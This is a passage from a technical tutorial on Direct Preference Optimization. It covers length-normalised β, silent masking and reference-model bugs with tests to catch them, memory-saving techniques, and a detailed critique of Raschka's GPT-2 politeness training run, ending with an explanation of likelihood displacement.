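           − (β/|y_l|) · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )
```

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. If the responses differ in length, they effectively have different values of β, and the partition functions in the derivation no longer cancel. The attraction is that a long response no longer affects the margin more just because it has more tokens.

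Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, and training has raised the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.01 and lowered that of every rejected token by 0.01. If we sum over tokens, the log-probability changes by 2.0 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The margin at β = 0.1 is therefore 0.25, and four-fifths of it comes from the longer response. If we average over tokens, the two responses contribute equally, but the difference is only 0.02. This gives a margin of 0.002 at β = 0.1, 0.1 at β = 5 and 0.2 at β = 10, so length-normalised recipes need a larger β.

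If both responses have the same length, multiplying β by that length makes the two versions identical. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses this to convert β. It averages the lengths of the two responses in each pair, then multiplies β by the median of these averages over the training data. A β of 0.05 becomes 18.2 for a dataset with a median of 364.5 tokens, and 13.6 for one with a median of 272.

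For 300-token responses, the same conversion turns β = 5 into about 0.017 in the original version, which lets the policy move several times further than the usual 0.1 does.

*Tulu 3* settled on length-normalised DPO with β = 5 after a small search. The team trained an early version of its 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with batches of 32 and averaged its scores on a set of benchmarks:

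| Log-probabilities | β | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Sum | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Average | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Average | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Average | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Average | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Average | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

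The results are weak evidence for averaging, even though only length-normalised DPO beat the starting model. The team tried the sum in only one configuration, with three passes through the data. With the same learning rate and number of passes, averaging with β = 5 did worse than the sum. Averaging gained 3.9 points when the team cut the passes from three to one, but they didn't test whether the sum would have gained as much. The results do show that too small a β can do harm, since the model lost nine points with β = 2.

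Other developers have used averages. Curci and colleagues tried β values of 5 and 10, and Lambert lists Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, among the models trained with length-normalised DPO. Libraries offer it as an option. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* has a setting called `preference_average_log_probs`, and Hugging Face calls the loss `sigmoid_norm`.

Switching from summed to averaged log-probabilities without changing β is a mistake that produces no error message. Hugging Face lists a single default β of 0.1 for its trainer. With averages, the gap in log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses would have to widen by 1, a huge change, to bring the margin to 0.1 and reduce the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.475. The weight would rarely fall much below 0.5, so training would come close to the unweighted version that produced strings of repeated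 words in the 2023 experiments.

### Errors that do not crash the program

**The mask is off by one** if the code shifts the tokens but trims the mask at the wrong end, with `mask[:, :-1]` instead of `mask[:, 1:]`. In the malaria example, the sum then leaves out "A" and starts at "parasitic". If the row has padding, the sum also includes one padding token. Leaving out the first word can remove much of the signal, because that word often determines what follows, as when a refusal starts with "I" and an answer with "A".

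**A missing stop token** leaves the loss with no direct information about when to finish, so the model may start to ramble or stop early. This usually happens when the tokeniser has no padding token of its own. Hugging Face's trainer then uses the end-of-text token for padding, a common workaround. A mask that excludes every padding token will then also exclude the real stop token. `make_batch` avoids this by building the mask from the length of each sequence.

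Some programs tokenise the prompt and response together, then tokenise the prompt alone to find where the response starts. This can go wrong because many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so the prompt may tokenise differently alone than with a response. For example, if the prompt is "The sky is " with a space at the end, and the responses are "blue." and "green.", the space can be a separate token when the prompt is tokenised alone but part of the response's first word when they are tokenised together.

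| Text | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | The · ␣sky · ␣is · ␣ | 4 |
| Prompt and response | The · ␣sky · ␣is · ␣blue · . | 5 |

The program masks the first four tokens of the full text, including "blue", so only the full stop and the stop token remain. It masks "green" in the same way, so the loss leaves out the only word that differs between the responses. Hugging Face's example avoids this problem by putting the space at the start of the response.

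**Leaving dropout on** makes the policy and the reference model give different probabilities even when their weights are identical, and the loss treats this noise as a difference in reward. The Hugging Face and EasyDeL training libraries both switch dropout off by default. *Tulu 3* also switched it off in its reward model and reinforcement learning runs, to make log-probabilities repeatable. Many recent models have no dropout, so code with this mistake may work on them but fail on an older model such as GPT-2.

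**The reference model changes during training.** Writing `ref = policy` without `deepcopy` gives one model two names, so the log-ratios are always zero and the gradient weight is always 0.5. The loss stays at 0.6931 while the policy keeps changing, and the weight never falls to slow those changes as it should. The reference model also changes if the two models are separate but the optimiser updates both. It then learns to make the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely, which also widens the margin and makes the training log look better than it should.

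### Tests

Before the first update, the loss on every pair must be ln 2, or 0.6931, because the policy is still a copy of the reference model. The gradient weight is then 0.5 for every pair, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses must reverse the gradient without changing its size. Later in training, the swap also changes the size. In the worked example above, the weight is 0.450 with the correct labels and would be 0.550 with them swapped.

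Both tests are easy to run before the first update, along with a slow calculation of the log-probability that uses no padding or shifting:

```python
@torch.no_grad()
def slow_logp(model, prompt, response):
    ids, mask = encode(prompt, response)
    total = 0.0
    for t, counts in enumerate(mask):
        if counts:
            logits = model(torch.tensor([ids[:t]], device=dev)).logits[0, -1]
            total += logits.log_softmax(-1)[ids[t]].item()
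    return total

few = pairs[:4]
flipped = [dict(p, chosen=p["rejected"], rejected=p["chosen"]) for p in few]
w = next(policy.parameters())

loss = losses_for(make_batch(few))[0].mean()
g1, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, w)
g2, = torch.autograd.grad(losses_for(make_batch(flipped))[0].mean(), w)
fast = response_logps(policy, *make_batch(few))[0].item()
slow = slow_logp(policy, few[0]["prompt"], few[0]["chosen"])

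assert abs(loss.item() - 0.6931) < 1e-3
assert (g1 + g2).norm() < 1e-3 * g1.norm()
assert abs(fast - slow) < 1e-2
```

The first test only compares the policy with the reference model, so it misses any mistake that affects both equally. A wrong mask, for example, still gives a loss of 0.6931. The slow calculation catches a wrong shift, but it uses the same `encode` function as the training code, so it cannot reveal a missing stop token. For that, it helps to print the tokens that count and read them:

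```python
ids, attn, mask = make_batch(few)
print(tok.decode(ids[0, 1:][mask[0, 1:].bool()]))
```

The output should be the response and its stop token, with nothing before or after.

Another test is to run ten updates on the same four pairs. The reference model's log-probabilities should be exactly unchanged, and the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen responses should have risen relative to those for the rejected ones. The policy's change will be tiny during warm-up, so a temporary learning rate of 10⁻⁵ makes it easier to see.

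| Mistake | Loss on the first batch | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask off by one | 0.6931 | Slow calculation |
| Missing stop token | 0.6931 | Printed tokens |
| Prompt tokenised differently in context | 0.6931 | Printed tokens |
| Dropout left on | Varies from run to run | First loss |
| Wrong model loaded as reference | Rarely 0.6931 | First loss |
| One response cut off from the gradient | 0.6931 | Swapped pair |
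| Policy and reference share weights | 0.6931, then no change | Ten updates |
| Optimiser also trains the reference | 0.6931 | Ten updates |
| Weights in bfloat16 | 0.6931, then little change | Ten updates |
| Minus sign missing from the margin | 0.6931 | Ten updates |

Dropout adds noise to the margins, which raises the average loss slightly above ln 2 because the loss is a convex function of the margin. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average loss is about 0.72. None of these tests can detect reversed chosen and rejected columns in the dataset, and the only way to catch that is to read some of the pairs.

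The loss normally stays near its starting value for a while even when everything works. In an example log from Thinking Machines, the loss was 0.684 after 50 steps, and 57% of the pairs had a positive margin.

### Saving memory

Training an 8-billion-parameter model in float32 takes 4 bytes per parameter for the weights and 4 for the gradients. AdamW, the most common optimiser, stores two running averages for each parameter, which take another 8 bytes and bring the total to 128 gigabytes. RMSprop stores only one, which saves 32 gigabytes. A copy of the reference model adds 32 gigabytes in float32 or 16 in bfloat16, and both models also need memory for intermediate results.

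Because the reference model never changes, it can score every response once, before training starts:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    for p in pairs:
        p["ref"] = response_logps(ref, *make_batch([p])).tolist()
del ref
```

The training loop then reads the two stored numbers for each pair instead of running the reference model. For the 271,409 pairs in the mix for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, these numbers would take up about 2 megabytes. Storing them also saves time when training makes several passes through the data.

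Lambert puts the saving at about half of peak memory. It should usually be smaller in full float32 training with AdamW, where the reference model's weights account for only 11% to 20% of the total by the arithmetic above. The saving can approach half when the weights take up most of the memory.

The stored log-probabilities are valid only for the exact text that the reference model scored, so you have to recompute them if you change the chat format or the length limit. They also can't be used with methods that update the reference model during training, and Hugging Face's trainer does not allow that combination.

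Low-rank adapters make even the temporary copy unnecessary. They leave each large weight matrix W frozen and add a correction made from two thin matrices:

```
W′ = W + s · B · A
```

where s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, then A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Together they have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W, and only these need gradients and running averages. B starts at zero, so the policy is initially identical to the original model. Switching the adapters off at any point in training recovers the reference model:

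```python
with torch.no_grad(), policy.disable_adapter():
    old = response_logps(policy, *batch)
```

Switching off the adapters gives the wrong reference model if DPO continues training the adapters from SFT, because it restores the model from before SFT. Merging the SFT adapters into the main weights before DPO solves the problem. If they aren't merged, the first loss will differ from 0.6931.

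The logits also take up a lot of memory. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries, so the logits for one sequence of 1,024 tokens take about 620 megabytes in float32. *Tulu 3* reduced peak memory by running the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately and by storing the reference log-probabilities. On Llama 3.1, the training losses were nearly identical with and without these changes.

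The gradient formula allows a further step. The weight is just a number, so a program can compute it first without tracking gradients, then process one response at a time:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    w = torch.sigmoid(-losses_for(batch, beta)[1])

half = len(w)
chosen = [t[:half] for t in batch]
rejected = [t[half:] for t in batch]
(-beta * w * response_logps(policy, *chosen)).mean().backward()
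(beta * w * response_logps(policy, *rejected)).mean().backward()
```

The gradients from the two `backward` calls add up to exactly the DPO gradient, and the program never has to hold intermediate results for both responses at the same time. But this requires an extra pass through the policy to compute the weight.

Gradient checkpointing, which Hugging Face's trainer uses by default, also saves memory but takes more time, because it recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. The Transformers library does this only when the model is in training mode, so a program that uses checkpointing has to turn off dropout by setting the dropout rates to zero rather than by calling `eval()`.

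### Training settings

Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, with a learning rate that rose from zero to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 updates. This warm-up is sensible with PyTorch's RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. That average starts at zero, so without warm-up the first update would be ten times its intended size. After 150 updates with steady gradients, updates are about 13% too large. AdamW, Hugging Face's default optimiser, corrects for this, which may be one reason the default settings have no warm-up.

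| | β | Learning rate | Pairs per update | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 150 updates |
| Hugging Face defaults | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 8 per device | None |
| *Tulu 3*, 8 billion parameters | 5, with averages | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 10% of training |
| *Tulu 3*, 70 billion parameters | 5, with averages | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 10% of training |
| Curci and colleagues | 5 or 10, with averages | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 10% of training |

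The default settings match the paper's β and learning rate, but the training run can still be very different. With 60,000 pairs on one graphics card, the default three passes in batches of eight make 22,500 updates, compared with about 940 for one pass in batches of 64. The default length limit can also differ between libraries. EasyDeL's is 512 tokens and Hugging Face's is 1,024, while *Tulu 3* uses 2,048.

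The learning rate deserves the most care. A good value for one dataset may be a poor one for another, even with the same model. When the *Tulu 3* team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on the final data mix, lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4. On an earlier mix, the same change reduced the score from 72.7 to 71.2. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ often badly damaged models trained on pairs from one larger and one smaller model, and they had to extend their search to lower rates.

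Adapters need a higher learning rate because they are trained from scratch and have few parameters. Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵ for them. Thinking Machines recommends a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for DPO in general, and suggests starting with β = 0.1.

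## A small training run on politeness data written by Llama 3.1

Sebastian Raschka trains GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to answer slightly more politely in *A brief introduction to DPO*, a free companion to his textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*. Llama 3.1 70B helped to write the preference data. The training run takes under two minutes, and its results are enough to compare DPO's training metrics with what the model writes afterwards. Raschka published the work as a notebook, which shows code next to its output, so anyone can check the training log against the loss formula.

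The notebook belongs to chapter 7 of the book's code repository. Raschka's outline in *LLMs from scratch*, written before the chapter existed, called it "Finetuning with Human Feedback". The finished chapter teaches SFT, and DPO has a separate folder outside the main code. An early version of the DPO code wasted memory by tracking gradients through the reference model, which Raschka has since fixed. The reference model itself never changed, because the optimiser held only the policy's parameters.

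### How Llama wrote the pairs

The data began as 1,100 short exercises from the SFT chapter, such as correcting a spelling or converting kilometres to metres, each with a reference answer. For every exercise, the program in Raschka's *Generating A Preference Dataset With Llama 3.1 70B And Ollama* picks "polite" or "impolite" at random, then prompts Llama to make the answer slightly more so while changing as little as possible. A polite rewrite becomes the chosen response and an impolite one the rejected response, with the original answer as the other half of the pair.

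| Exercise | Chosen | Rejected | Llama's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling of "Ocassion" | The correct spelling is 'Occasion.' | The correct spelling is obviously 'Occasion.' | Rejected |
| Give an antonym of "complicated" | A suitable antonym for 'complicated' would be 'simple'. | An antonym of 'complicated' is 'simple'. | Chosen |
| Correct "He go to the park every day." | He goes to the park every day. | He goes to the stupid park every single day. | Rejected |

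Llama ran locally through Ollama, a program for running open models, and generated all 1,100 rewrites in 17 minutes. The download was 39 gigabytes, about four and a half bits per parameter, so this was a compressed version of the model.

The temperature was 0, so each rewrite is nearly repeatable. The dataset still changes between runs because the random choice between polite and impolite has no fixed seed. For example, Llama wrote a polite version of the park sentence in a trial on the first five exercises, but the final dataset has the rude one above.

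### What a small edit isolates

Two independent answers to a question usually differ in facts, length and layout as well as tone, so a preference for one could be about any of these. When Llama changes only a word or two, few explanations other than tone remain. For example, both responses about "Occasion" give the same correct spelling, so the pair contains almost no information about spelling.

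The gradient shows the same thing. Both responses have the same tokens in the same context up to the first difference, so the upward push on those tokens in the chosen response cancels the downward push on them in the rejected one. "The correct spelling is" therefore contributes nothing, and the first tokens that do contribute are "obviously" in one response and the quoted word in the other. The pushes on the text after the edit should nearly cancel, but not exactly, because its context differs by a word.

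This cancellation is exact only if the code sums the log-probabilities. Raschka averages them, so shared text counts for slightly more in the shorter response. In the park pair, the chosen response's average covers 12 tokens and the rejected one's covers 14. Each token in their shared opening therefore has a net weight of 1/12 − 1/14, or about 0.012, which is about a seventh of the 1/12 weight on a token found only in the chosen response.

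The coin flip also makes Llama's rewrite the rejected response half the time, so Llama's authorship alone doesn't predict which response is chosen. If Llama had written only polite versions, every chosen response would be Llama's and every rejected one would come from the original dataset. GPT-2 could then have lowered the loss by picking up any of Llama's habits.

### How polite the polite answers are

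In the trial, Llama's polite version of the park sentence was "He goes to the park daily, if I'm not mistaken." The added phrase expresses doubt more than politeness, and it makes the answer worse because the user wanted a corrected sentence, not one with an extra remark in it. The final dataset doesn't contain this rewrite, but the same prompt produced everything in it.

The word "stupid" in the rude version is a related fault. It insults the park rather than the user, and it changes the meaning of a sentence that only needed its grammar corrected. A model could learn to avoid such responses because they are inaccurate, without learning anything about politeness.

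Several other polite rewrites are only longer or more formal. "45 kilometers is 45000 meters" became "45 kilometers is equivalent to 45000 meters", and a sentence about people who went for a walk in the rain became "Although it was raining outside, they still decided to go for a walk." Only one of the six polite rewrites shown in the two notebooks includes an obvious courtesy, "I'd be happy to help!", before naming the capital of Greece. All five impolite rewrites are recognisably rude or condescending, including one that begins "Here are your precious square numbers".

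Eleven examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the impolite half of the data has clearer labels than the polite half. This may be because a unit conversion leaves little room for politeness and Llama had instructions to change very little.

### The original answer on both sides

GPT-2 learned to give the original answers during SFT, but DPO treats that kind of answer as the rejected one in about half the pairs. With a fair coin, this should be about 467 of the 935 training pairs, give or take 15.

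The labels are consistent, because they rank polite responses above the originals and the originals above impolite ones. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this ranking with scores of 1, 0 and −1. The impolite pairs train GPT-2 to avoid words such as "stupid", which it would hardly ever have written in reply to these exercises. The polite pairs train it to move from its usual answers towards Llama's wording, and only this change would be visible in ordinary use.

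The loss can therefore improve a lot without any visible gain in politeness. A simple precaution is to log the margin separately for each half.

### Checks before training

The dataset keeps the original answer in a field called `output`, so a few lines of Python can separate the halves and find the most obvious problems:

```python
polite = [d for d in data if d["rejected"] == d["output"]]
rude = [d for d in data if d["chosen"] == d["output"]]
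same = [d for d in data if d["chosen"] == d["rejected"]]
prompts = {(d["instruction"], d["input"]) for d in data}

def extra(rows):
    return sum(len(d["chosen"]) - len(d["rejected"]) for d in rows) / len(rows)

print(len(polite), len(rude), len(same), len(data) - len(prompts))
print(extra(polite), extra(rude), extra(data))
```

The first line of output gives the size of each half, the number of pairs where Llama changed nothing, and the number of repeated exercises. An unchanged pair always has a margin of zero and contributes no gradient, so it only wastes computation. A repeated exercise matters more if one copy is in the training data and the other is in the validation data, because the validation loss then partly measures memorisation. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, and this code won't find them.

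The second line gives the average number of extra characters in the chosen response. In the examples above, Llama usually lengthened an answer whether it made it polite or impolite, so the chosen response should be longer than the rejected one in the polite half and shorter in the impolite half. The two effects cancel only if they are about the same size. If the insults add more text than the courtesies, the dataset as a whole favours shorter answers.

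In a later comparison of SFT and DPO, Raschka warns that a model can learn repeated preferences for verbosity or certain phrases more strongly than intended. A useful check is to count which words are much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. If "would" and "suitable" top the list, the model may learn little beyond those words.

People need to check whether the labels are right, because code can't. They could read 100 pairs in random order, with the labels hidden, and record which response is more polite and whether both are correct. If they agree with 90 of the labels, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The two halves should again be scored separately, since a good score on the insults could hide a poor one on the courtesies.

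### The run

Raschka trains on the first 935 pairs and keeps the next 110 for testing and the last 55 for validation. He makes one pass through the training data in batches of eight, with AdamW, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1. That makes 116 updates, with seven pairs left over. The run took 1.69 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Raschka estimates four minutes on a smaller L4 and half an hour on a MacBook Air. He stops after one pass because longer DPO training can make a model write nonsense.

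The starting model was not very good. Llama 3 scored its answers at just over 50 out of 100 on average, according to the summary of chapter 7 by the book's publisher, Manning.

### Reading the loss and the margin

Raschka's log reports the loss and margin every five updates. The last two columns below are calculated from his validation margins:

| Step | Validation loss | Logged margin | Margin × β | Loss at that margin |
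|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.693 |
| 25 | 0.676 | 0.359 | 0.036 | 0.675 |
| 50 | 0.659 | 0.734 | 0.073 | 0.657 |
| 75 | 0.642 | 1.121 | 0.112 | 0.639 |
| 100 | 0.627 | 1.500 | 0.150 | 0.621 |
| 115 | 0.620 | 1.682 | 0.168 | 0.613 |

Raschka's code logs the rewards without multiplying them by β, although the loss does include β. This is why the final reward margin is logged as 1.68 and the loss as 0.620, when a margin of 1.68 should give a loss of about 0.17. With β = 0.1, the true margin is 0.168, which gives a loss of −log σ(0.168), or 0.613. The original DPO code, which Lambert reproduces, multiplies the logged rewards by β as well, so Raschka's reward figures need dividing by ten before anyone compares them with a log from another library.

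The remaining gap, between 0.613 and 0.620, contains information about individual pairs. The loss curve bends upwards, so the average loss over pairs with different margins is higher than the loss at their average margin. For small margins, the gap is about one-eighth of the variance:

```
average loss ≈ −log σ(mean margin) + variance / 8
```

A gap of 0.007 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.24, or 2.4 in the logged units, which is larger than the average margin. If the margins had a bell-shaped distribution, about a quarter of the validation pairs would still have a negative margin at the end of training. Raschka doesn't log the share of pairs with a positive margin, which would give the actual figure.

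The log is also consistent with the worry about the two halves. If the impolite pairs had all reached a logged margin of 3.36 and the polite pairs had stayed at zero, the average margin would be 1.68, as in the log. The loss would be 0.616, slightly closer to the reported figure than if every pair had reached 1.68. The real split is probably less extreme, but we can't rule out the extreme one from either curve.

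Both curves are smoother for validation than for training because the validation figures come from the same 40 pairs each time. The code uses only the first five validation batches and doesn't shuffle them, whereas the training figures come from a new random sample of 40 pairs at each check. At step 90 the training margin was 0.964, about half its value five steps earlier or later, probably because of an unlucky sample. The validation margin is also imprecise, despite its smooth curve. Margins for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 2.4, so an average over 40 pairs has a standard error of about 0.4, and the margin on a fresh set of similar exercises could easily be 1.3 or 2.1.

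### How far the model moved

A reward margin of 0.168 corresponds to a large change in probability. The logged margin of 1.68 is an average per token, so a typical token in a chosen response became about 5.4 times as probable relative to a typical token in a rejected one. If both responses have 20 tokens, their log-ratio has risen by 20 × 1.68, or about 34. The ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is then roughly 400 trillion times what it was before training.

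With the usual summed loss and β = 0.1, a change of 34 would give a reward margin of 3.4 and a gradient weight of 0.03, so training on that pair would nearly have stopped. In Raschka's run the weight was still about 0.46 at the end, down from 0.5 at the start.

This happens because Raschka averages the log-probabilities but uses a β meant for sums. For a 20-token response, β = 0.1 with averages is equivalent to β = 0.005 with sums. His run stayed under control because it was short, not because of the loss. With such a small effective β, the loss would keep falling for a long time, so its steady decline is a poor reason to continue training. Raschka encourages readers to try training a bit longer, though he repeats his warning about nonsense.

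### Two other choices in the code

GPT-2 learned in SFT to begin each answer with a "Response" heading, and the mask includes the heading's four tokens in the average. These tokens are identical in every response, so they mostly dilute the differences between responses. In the park pair, they are four of the 12 tokens averaged for the chosen response.

The mask also leaves out the end-of-text token, because the code uses the same token for padding. This seems to do little harm in this run. In the sample that Raschka prints after training, the model answers "The book is a treat." and then produces the end token. It then generates another exercise, but only because the printing function doesn't stop at that token. A longer run, or one with longer answers, would be a harder test.

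### Two opposite statements about β

Raschka gives two contradictory explanations of β in the notebook. In the introduction, he writes that increasing β reduces the divergence between the policy and the reference model. In an almost identical paragraph next to the loss function, he writes that increasing β increases the divergence.

The introduction has the right conclusion. Lambert and Thinking Machines both describe a larger β as more conservative. β multiplies the difference in log-probabilities, so with a larger β, a smaller change in the model is enough to make the loss small. The second version is an easy mistake to make because a larger β does make the loss more sensitive to that difference. Wolfe made the same mistake in a newsletter article on DPO, writing that higher values update the model more aggressively, and a reader questioned it in the comments.

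Later in the notebook, Raschka suggests raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 to weaken the effect of DPO. This would probably make only a modest difference in such a short run. The larger β multiplies every gradient by five, but AdamW's rescaling removes most of that factor. The remaining difference is in the gradient weight, which at a logged margin of 1.68 would be 0.30 with β = 0.5, compared with 0.46 with β = 0.1. The learning rate and the number of updates affect the final model much more.

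### Before and after

Raschka prints answers to six exercises that were not in the training data, from the model before and after DPO:

| Exercise | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Make "The chef cooks the meal every day" passive | The meal is cooked every day by the chef. | The meal is prepared by the chef. |
| Noun or verb: "Dance" | "Dance" can be classified as a verb. | The input string "Dance" could be classified as a verb. |
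| Use a metaphor for an interesting book | The book is a treat. | Unchanged |
| Use a simile for a fast car | The car is as fast as a cheetah. | Unchanged |
| Name the cloud type associated with thunderstorms | A thunderstorm is a type of storm that typically produces thunder or lightning. | The type of cloud typically associated with thunderstorms is a cumulus. |
| Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice* | The author of 'Pride and Prejudice' is Jane Austen. | Unchanged |

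Half the answers are the same word for word, even though the probabilities of the validation pairs shifted a lot. DPO can make one particular response far less likely than another without changing which answer the model generates.

Raschka cites "Dance" as evidence of a more polite style because "could" sounds more tentative than "can". That is fair, but the sentence is also longer and more formal. Packt's *Creating our own preference dataset*, a lesson on teaching a model an author's writing style, warns that DPO tends to make models verbose and very formal. We therefore can't tell from one changed verb whether the model learned politeness or just showed that tendency.

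The passive sentence got worse. The new version drops "every day" and replaces "cooked" with "prepared", so it is no longer a faithful conversion.

The cloud answer is wrong both before and after DPO; the correct answer is cumulonimbus. Before DPO, GPT-2 described a thunderstorm and didn't name a cloud. Afterwards it answered cumulus, in a sentence that follows the wording of the question. This is closer to a useful answer, and it might reflect the many training responses that repeat the question's wording, but it might equally be luck. DPO on these pairs had little chance of teaching GPT-2 the right cloud, because the method used to make them keeps the facts the same in the chosen and rejected responses.

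None of the six answers contains a courtesy that a user would notice, so the samples don't show that the model became more polite. They are evidence that training changed it slightly without breaking it.

### What would show a real change in politeness

Raschka uses only three of the 110 test exercises. For a proper comparison, both models could answer all 110, and a judge could pick the more polite answer in each pair with the models' names hidden. An LLM judge should compare each pair in both orders and should not be a Llama model, since Llama wrote the polite examples. People should check a sample of its verdicts.

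If half the answers are unchanged, as in Raschka's samples, 55 comparisons remain. The trained model would need to win at least 36 of these, or 65%, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A small improvement could easily go undetected, so more exercises would help.

The judge should also assess whether the answer is correct, because a model that says "if I'm not mistaken" after every sentence might win on politeness but be less useful. The comparison should account for length too, since some judges favour longer answers.

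The most informative control is to swap the chosen and rejected responses and train again. If GPT-2 learned about politeness, the reversed run should make it ruder. If both runs produce stiff phrases such as "the input string", the labels had little effect on them. Ordinary SFT on the chosen responses would show whether the rejected ones added anything. Each run takes two minutes, so it is practical to repeat them all with several random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

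Another useful test would be to write new prompts that give the model a reason to be polite, such as a user insisting on a wrong spelling or complaining that the last answer was useless. The training exercises contain few prompts like these, so a good result would mean that the model had learned something more general than a few substitutions. A poor result wouldn't be surprising, because the model has only 355 million parameters and saw fewer than a thousand pairs.

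### DPO as a teaching exercise

Raschka's example is useful for students because the pairs are only a sentence long, and it is easy to see what the model is supposed to learn. However, it is hard to measure whether the model has learned it.

Some other teaching versions use benchmarks, which give a clear score, but students can't see the cause of a change as directly as they can with a pair that differs by one word. Tunix's *DPO Demo with math (gsm8k)* trains Gemma 3 1B with low-rank adapters and tests it on maths problems, where a program can count the right answers. Thinking Machines evaluates a Llama 3.2 1B model on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403*, students build preference data and work through the loss before reaching the full training pipeline.

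Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, recommends DPO or SFT as the first exercise for readers of his book, because neither requires running a reward model or generating new responses during training. His companion code suggests settings to vary, with a question to answer about each. In his lecture, he shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin between chosen and rejected responses widens while the chosen responses can become less probable. Raschka's code stores the rewards for chosen and rejected responses separately but prints only their difference, so readers can't tell from his log whether the same thing happened to GPT-2, though one more line of code would plot both rewards.

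University courses use DPO in similar ways. Batra has students implement it from scratch in *Part 6* of a series of teaching notebooks, after an example in which a model might write a creative, dull or offensive poem. Bennett, Padmanabhan and Weissberg varied the data in their final project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. They added synthetic examples and ran DPO again to see what changed.

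Raschka's notebook would suit that kind of project. A student could replace the averages with sums, keep β at 0.1 and predict the new curves before running it. The loss should fall much faster for the same change in the model, and the gradient weight should start to slow the training, as it was designed to.

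## Falling probabilities, length and over-training, and changes to the loss

Raschka's log prints only the margin between the two responses, and a margin can grow in more than one way. In the table below, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −13 and the rejected one −14, as in the earlier worked example, and β is 0.1:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Reward margin | Loss | Probability of the chosen response |
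|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −13 | −14 | 0 | 0.693 | – |
| Policy A | −12 | −15 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 2.7 times the reference |
| Policy B | −14 | −17 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.37 times the reference |

The loss is the same for both policies, although policy B has become much less likely to give the preferred response. The rejected response also lost probability under policy B. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so other responses must have gained what these two lost, and the DPO loss for this pair doesn't depend on which ones.

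Several groups noticed in 2024 that DPO often behaves like policy B. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Where the probability goes

Earlier explanations had blamed small models, the initial SFT stage, or the complications of having many training examples and long responses. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes with a very simple experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They ran DPO on a single prompt, with one chosen token and one rejected token. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts:

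| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
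| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Much of the displacement is harmless because the probability moves to a token with the same meaning, such as "Yes" with a space in front. The harmful cases occur when the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

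The cause lies in a model's last layer. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and has another vector W for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. When both responses are single tokens, the softmax normaliser cancels from the difference in their log-probabilities:

```
log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = (W_w − W_l) · h
```

To increase this difference, training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. That raises the logit of every token whose vector points the same way, whether or not it appears in the pair. In this invented example with two-dimensional vectors, h starts at (−1, 2) and each step adds "No" minus "Never", or (1, 1):

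| Token | Vector | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The first coordinate represents how affirmative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so "No" minus "Never" points towards "Yes". DPO raises the log-ratio of "No" to "Never" from 1 to 5, as intended, but it also changes the model's answer.

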